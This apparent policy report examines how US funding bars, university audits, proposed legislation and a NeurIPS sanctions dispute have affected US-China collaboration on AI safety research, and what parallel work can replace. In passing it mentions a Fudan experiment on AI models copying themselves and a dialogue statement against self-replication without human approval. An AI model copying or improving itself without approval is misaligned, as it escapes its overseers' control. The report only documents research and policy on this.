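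If the Fudan scientist moved to Tsinghua and had no other listed ties, the Pentagon's bar would no longer apply, even though the paper, the data and both authors were the same. The bar covers anyone a listed university employs, so it applies to some researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory because they also work for Fudan or Shanghai Jiao Tong.

### Could safety research get a waiver?

The funding bar, the May bill and the Senate's contract ban all treat AI safety like any other subject. Hawley's bill does not distinguish between research that makes AI safer and research that makes it more powerful. Zhang's account of the SAFE Research Act mentions case-by-case waivers but no exemption for particular fields. A joint safety project covered by one of these rules would therefore need an official's permission.

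Of the safety research, verification best fits the May bill's second ground for a waiver, because Americans working alone would struggle to produce a method that Beijing trusts. The paper on testing AI agents fits less well, since an American team could probably have written something similar without Fudan. The professor would have to show that her colleague contributed something she couldn't get elsewhere, such as access to an unreleased Chinese model.

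Under the Pentagon's current bar, she would have to argue that the work served American national security. She could say that Chinese AI agents might attack American systems by accident and that better tests would make this less likely. An official might accept that argument but would also have to consider whether better tests could help China build more reliable military AI.

The Senate's proposed waiver procedure would be slow for a field that changes so quickly. A university that wanted to sign an agreement on 1 June 2028 would have to apply by 2 February and might not get an answer until 2 April. By the time the scientists could begin, the developer might have replaced the model they had planned to test. The first waiver would last a year.

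Congress could make waivers easier to get by telling agencies to presume that certain low-risk work, such as published incident procedures or research on verification, should be approved. Without that instruction, officials have little reason to grant a waiver. Under the May bill, they would have to send Congress the name of anyone they exempted and defend the decision, but nobody would ask them to justify a refusal.

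## What have the restrictions done to joint work on AI safety?

The restrictions have probably discouraged some joint work on AI safety, but nobody has measured how much. The most direct count of US-China papers in the field ends in 2022, before today's funding rules took effect. Surveys and university audits suggest that American scientists and universities often give up more joint work than the law requires. China has its own barriers, and American companies have kept their most capable models away from Chinese testers. Scientists in both countries still publish openly, meet in unofficial dialogues and test models that anyone can download.

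### Are there fewer joint papers?

In 2017 China passed Britain as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety authors, and Bucknall and colleagues found that it still held that position in 2022. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the records were incomplete. They counted a paper with American, Chinese and British authors once for each foreign country, so some of these joint papers come from large teams whose American and Chinese members may have had little contact.

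No comparable count for later years seems to have been published, so the figures can't show the effect of the Pentagon's funding bar. Any effect would also be delayed, because a project can keep producing papers for a year or more after losing its funding.

Joint US-China research on AI as a whole grew rapidly after 2010, but the growth had slowed sharply by 2021. American and Chinese researchers wrote 9,660 AI papers together that year, about five times as many as in 2010 and nearly three times as many as Americans wrote with British colleagues, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a rise of only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the smallest since 2010. ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, put the rise at about 3%. Japanese government analysts found that joint US-China research in all fields fell by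 5% that year, so joint work on AI was holding up better than joint research overall.

The most recent figures come from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Knight reports in *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* that 141 of the 2025 papers involved collaboration between the two countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. An AI program sorted the papers for WIRED magazine, so the counts may contain errors.

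Longer studies found that US-China research collaboration peaked in 2019. Zhang (2026) concluded that politics and industrial strategy increasingly shape who works with whom in AI. Her study of 1.4 million publications found that the US-China partnership in AI was strongest that year, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, found the same peak across 74 critical technologies. ASPI calculated that American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but just over a quarter now.

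### Restrictions or Chinese growth?

ASPI credits security policies with part of the decline. But its main measure, collaboration intensity, can fall even if every joint project continues. The formula is

*C* / √(*A* × *B*),

where *C* is the number of joint papers, with less weight for those that involve other countries, and *A* and *B* are the two countries' total outputs. Suppose Americans and Chinese write 100 papers together each year and each country publishes 1,000. The intensity is 10%. If China's output grows to 4,000 and nothing else changes, the intensity falls to 5%.

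ASPI found that joint work had also declined before this adjustment, a drop that Chinese growth alone doesn't explain. But the pandemic stopped most travel between the two countries in early 2020, so 2019 would be a likely peak even without new restrictions.

*The Securitization of Science* (2026) makes a stronger case that Chinese growth explains the decline in collaboration. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields it examined, including by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If security rules were the main cause, engineering should have had a much larger drop than psychology. However, the study counts co-authors from every country, so American restrictions could still have reduced work with Americans in particular.

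The two countries' collaboration on AI was also weakening long before the present rules. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that they collaborated less than expected and that the shortfall grew between 2000 and 2021. They can still be the world's largest pair of partners because both publish so much.

Restrictions probably account for some of the decline since 2019, but the publication data can't separate their effect from the pandemic's or from China's growth. The data also miss projects that scientists decided not to start.

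### What the university audits ended

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their ties with institutions on its Section 1286 list and to review organisations linked to former Confucius Institutes, which taught Chinese language and culture. Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026) reports that the universities had until 31 August to say what they had found and what they had done about it, or risk losing federal research money.

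The Pentagon didn't name the universities, but an anonymous official said they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026). Global Times (2026) repeats a Fox News report that also lists the University of California, Berkeley, and several others.

On 19 October the Pentagon announced that the audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", or roughly three per university. Some were "precautionary" and concerned organisations that weren't on the list, according to the announcement as reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer (2026). The Pentagon gave no breakdown. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026), it also didn't indicate that any of the 30 universities would lose money.

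It isn't known whether any of the 80 actions concerned AI. The announcement doesn't mention AI or describe any of the projects. MIT and Berkeley each produced more than 400 AI safety papers between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO's *AI safety*, so it would be a little surprising if the audits had missed the field entirely. But a "termination-related action" could be anything from stopping an experiment to cancelling an unused agreement.

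Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education told the Associated Press that most of its members had already moved away from partnerships with listed institutions in the years after the first list. Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong were added to the list only in July, so the audits may have affected them more than they affected military universities that had been on it for years. The two-week reporting deadline also gave universities a good reason to end doubtful partnerships rather than investigate them.

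Weng Dongdong, who works on virtual reality at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Global Times that American partners had repeatedly ended joint work since his university was added to the list, and that such partnerships had become extremely scarce. Global Times is a state newspaper and Weng has an interest in the matter, but universities' own accounts of moving away from listed institutions fit what he says.

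China's commerce ministry said on 23 October that the audits coerced American institutions into "taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026).

### Caution beyond what the law requires

Most surveys of scientists' fears date from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began in 2018 and has since ended. It was meant to prosecute economic espionage, but ASPI says that at first it mainly prosecuted academics who had failed to disclose Chinese ties when applying for federal grants.

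The Committee of 100 (2021), an organisation of Chinese Americans, published a survey of nearly 2,000 scientists at 83 large American universities. In it, 23.8% of Chinese respondents said they had cancelled plans to collaborate with China, compared with 5.8% of the others. About half of the Chinese respondents and 12% of the others feared government surveillance.

In a smaller survey, of 123 Chinese faculty members at the University of Michigan, a third had considered not applying for federal grants. Of these roughly 40 people, 88% feared liability for mistakes in their paperwork and 60% thought that working with China would create suspicion. Many were evidently afraid of breaking disclosure rules by accident, even though the collaboration itself was legal.

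*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. China Daily (2023) reports that 65% of them worried about collaborating with Chinese researchers or institutions and 61% had thought of leaving the United States. The much lower figure in the earlier survey suggests that such worry doesn't always lead scientists to cancel projects.

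None of these surveys singled out AI safety, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer. The surveys also predate the current funding bar, which threatens a wider group of researchers. The surveys are good evidence that enforcement can deter legal work, but they don't measure how many AI safety projects it has prevented.

Scientists with no Chinese background also avoid such work. A professor of environmental science told Inside Higher Ed that many researchers in the United States now avoid collaboration with China "to avoid the hassle". In AI, Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that he had seen very few collaborations, if any, between the two countries, and that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. His impression doesn't fit well with the 141 joint papers at NeurIPS, but those would be easy to miss among more than 5,000 papers.

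Reviewers may be cautious too. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* describes two randomised survey experiments in which geopolitical pressure affected how scientists and officials judged research proposals. A joint project could therefore lose its funding even if no rule forbids it and its researchers are willing to take the risk.

The table compares some cautious decisions with what US law requires.

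| Decision | Does US law require it? |
|---|---|
| Ending a Pentagon-funded project with a listed university | Yes, unless the Pentagon grants a waiver |
| Ending an ordinary research tie with a university on no US list | Generally no |
| Declining to give a talk in China about published work | Generally no |
| Giving up federal grants to avoid disclosure mistakes | No |

Such caution can still be sensible for a professor, who gains one paper from a joint project but could cost her university a lot of money by making a mistake. The Vanguard USA reports that in August 2026 Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle claims that it had failed to disclose employees' Chinese affiliations on federally funded projects.

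Universities also don't know how officials will interpret the rules. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reports that after the July update some universities tightened their checks on co-authorship and even informal exchanges. The law may soon require some of this caution. Hsiao's *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation said in July it intended to introduce its ban on work with restricted organisations in fiscal 2027.

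### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 a mistake about US sanctions led to a Chinese boycott. The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in California and must obey US sanctions law. On 23 March it published a handbook for that year's conference that linked to a broad government database of restricted organisations. The link implied that researchers from Huawei, SenseTime and many other Chinese organisations could no longer submit papers.

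NeurIPS later said that the database covered a "significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow. It blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, apologised and corrected the policy within four days.

By then Chinese scientific bodies had responded. The China Computer Federation urged researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to attend and said it would no longer count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists for its programmes, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*.

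The association kept this policy after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared for their careers at home. China had overtaken the United States in papers at NeurIPS only the year before. An American legal error therefore gave Chinese researchers a lasting reason to avoid one of the main places where the two countries' AI scientists meet.

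### Barriers on the Chinese side

There is little evidence of Chinese travel limits. Reuters, in the report carried by The Standard, said that China had reportedly stopped two executives of Manus, an AI start-up, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed its $2 billion sale to Meta. Because that dispute was over a company's sale, it doesn't show that China stops safety researchers from travelling abroad, although other AI specialists may have taken it as a warning.

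China's data laws could also delay joint work. Companies need a government security assessment before exporting data classed as important, which might slow the exchange of incident logs or records of how people use a model. Published test results are much easier to share. Nobody appears to have measured how often these laws affect AI safety projects.

Foreign testers also can't easily join an existing Chinese inspection scheme. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service. But current rules don't give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Under China's latest safety framework, developers should check safety during training, but the framework is only guidance.

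Neither Chinese nor US regulations require embedded evaluators. Amodei proposed in September giving outside testers employee-level access to American laboratories, but Zhao points out that the same essay calls for measures to preserve the US lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Beijing is unlikely to copy the idea simply because an American company recommends it. If both countries adopted such a system, their evaluators could compare methods without entering each other's laboratories.

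### Closed models and company decisions

Anthropic left Chinese institutions out of Project Glasswing and refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. The law probably didn't require either decision in April, given the Commerce Department's published opinions on remote use. But a company could reasonably refuse to give such a model to an institution it couldn't vet.

Political risk gives companies another reason to refuse. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo as calling Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive" in the United States.

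China gets some protection despite the exclusion. If a Glasswing member finds and fixes a flaw in widely used software, Chinese hospitals and banks that install the update benefit too. But they get no such help with software that only Chinese organisations use, and Chinese specialists can't check for themselves how dangerous Mythos is.

Companies used to work together much more closely. Bill Gates set up Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers. Bucknall and colleagues cite the lab as an example of how American ventures in China advanced AI worldwide. They also note that such ventures considerably strengthened China's technology industry, so many in Washington wouldn't want to repeat them.

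### What continues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries and mainly produce joint statements. At their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The statement is not binding, but officials could use it as a starting point for defining a serious AI incident.

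Smaller meetings also continue. On 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, the American group that organises the dialogues, met scholars at Fudan to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The Pentagon listed Fudan four months later, so a professor with a Pentagon grant might now hesitate to attend a similar meeting.

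The Singapore Consensus, which scientists from both countries helped write, lists shared research priorities but leaves each group to do its own research.

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, reviews existing research on what general-purpose AI can do and how dangerous it is. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. More than 100 experts wrote it under the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio. China backed the report, but the United States declined to, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). The report gives officials in both countries a common account of the science, but it didn't involve a new testing programme.

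China remains outside the main official network of AI testers. Several governments, including the United States, launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not known to have joined since, so its testers do not regularly take part when the member governments compare methods.

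Open publication reaches many more people than any of these meetings. ETO estimates that 6,772 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had Chinese authors and 11,829 had American ones, and that China's yearly output grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for the United States. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a computer model selects the articles using a very broad definition of safety, and that the data omit work published only in Chinese.

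*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three of the main AI conferences, including NeurIPS, and found that the share about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Researchers in the US or China can read these papers without a partner in the other country.

The two countries also test each other's models. The US government's testing centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, and the Fudan team that studied self-copying tested one of Meta's models. The models were open, so neither side needed a joint project or the developer's permission.

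### Can parallel work replace joint research?

Two university teams working in parallel can do much of what they would do together on published methods and open models, but parallel work is a poor substitute where the research depends on closed models, private records or mutual trust.

| Task | What researchers can do separately | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on which abilities are dangerous | Meet in unofficial dialogues | Commitments from governments and companies |
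| Learn how the other side tests models | Read its papers | Failed experiments and secret test questions |
| Test the other side's models | Download the open ones | Access to closed and unreleased models |
| Investigate a cross-border incident | Study public accounts | The developer's logs and a contact who can explain them |
| Build a verification method both sides trust | Develop and publish designs | Joint trials on equipment that both have checked |

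The substitutes serve American researchers better than Chinese ones, because many of the best Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. To get Beijing to take seriously a danger in a closed American model, Washington has to ask Chinese officials to trust American test results they can't reproduce.

Separate teams may also miss ideas that they would have found together. In *China and the US Produce More Impactful AI Research When Collaborating Together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) studied 5 million AI papers and more than 350,000 scientists, and found that joint work had more impact. This may partly reflect who collaborates, since leading scientists find foreign partners more easily. The finding is still a reason to doubt that two separate papers are always worth as much as one joint paper.

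An American laboratory that doubts the result of the Fudan experiment on self-copying can download the same models and repeat the experiment without working with the Fudan team. But if it gets a different result, the quickest way to find out why is for the two teams to compare their code and logs. If a Pentagon grant funds the American team, that exchange might now need a waiver.
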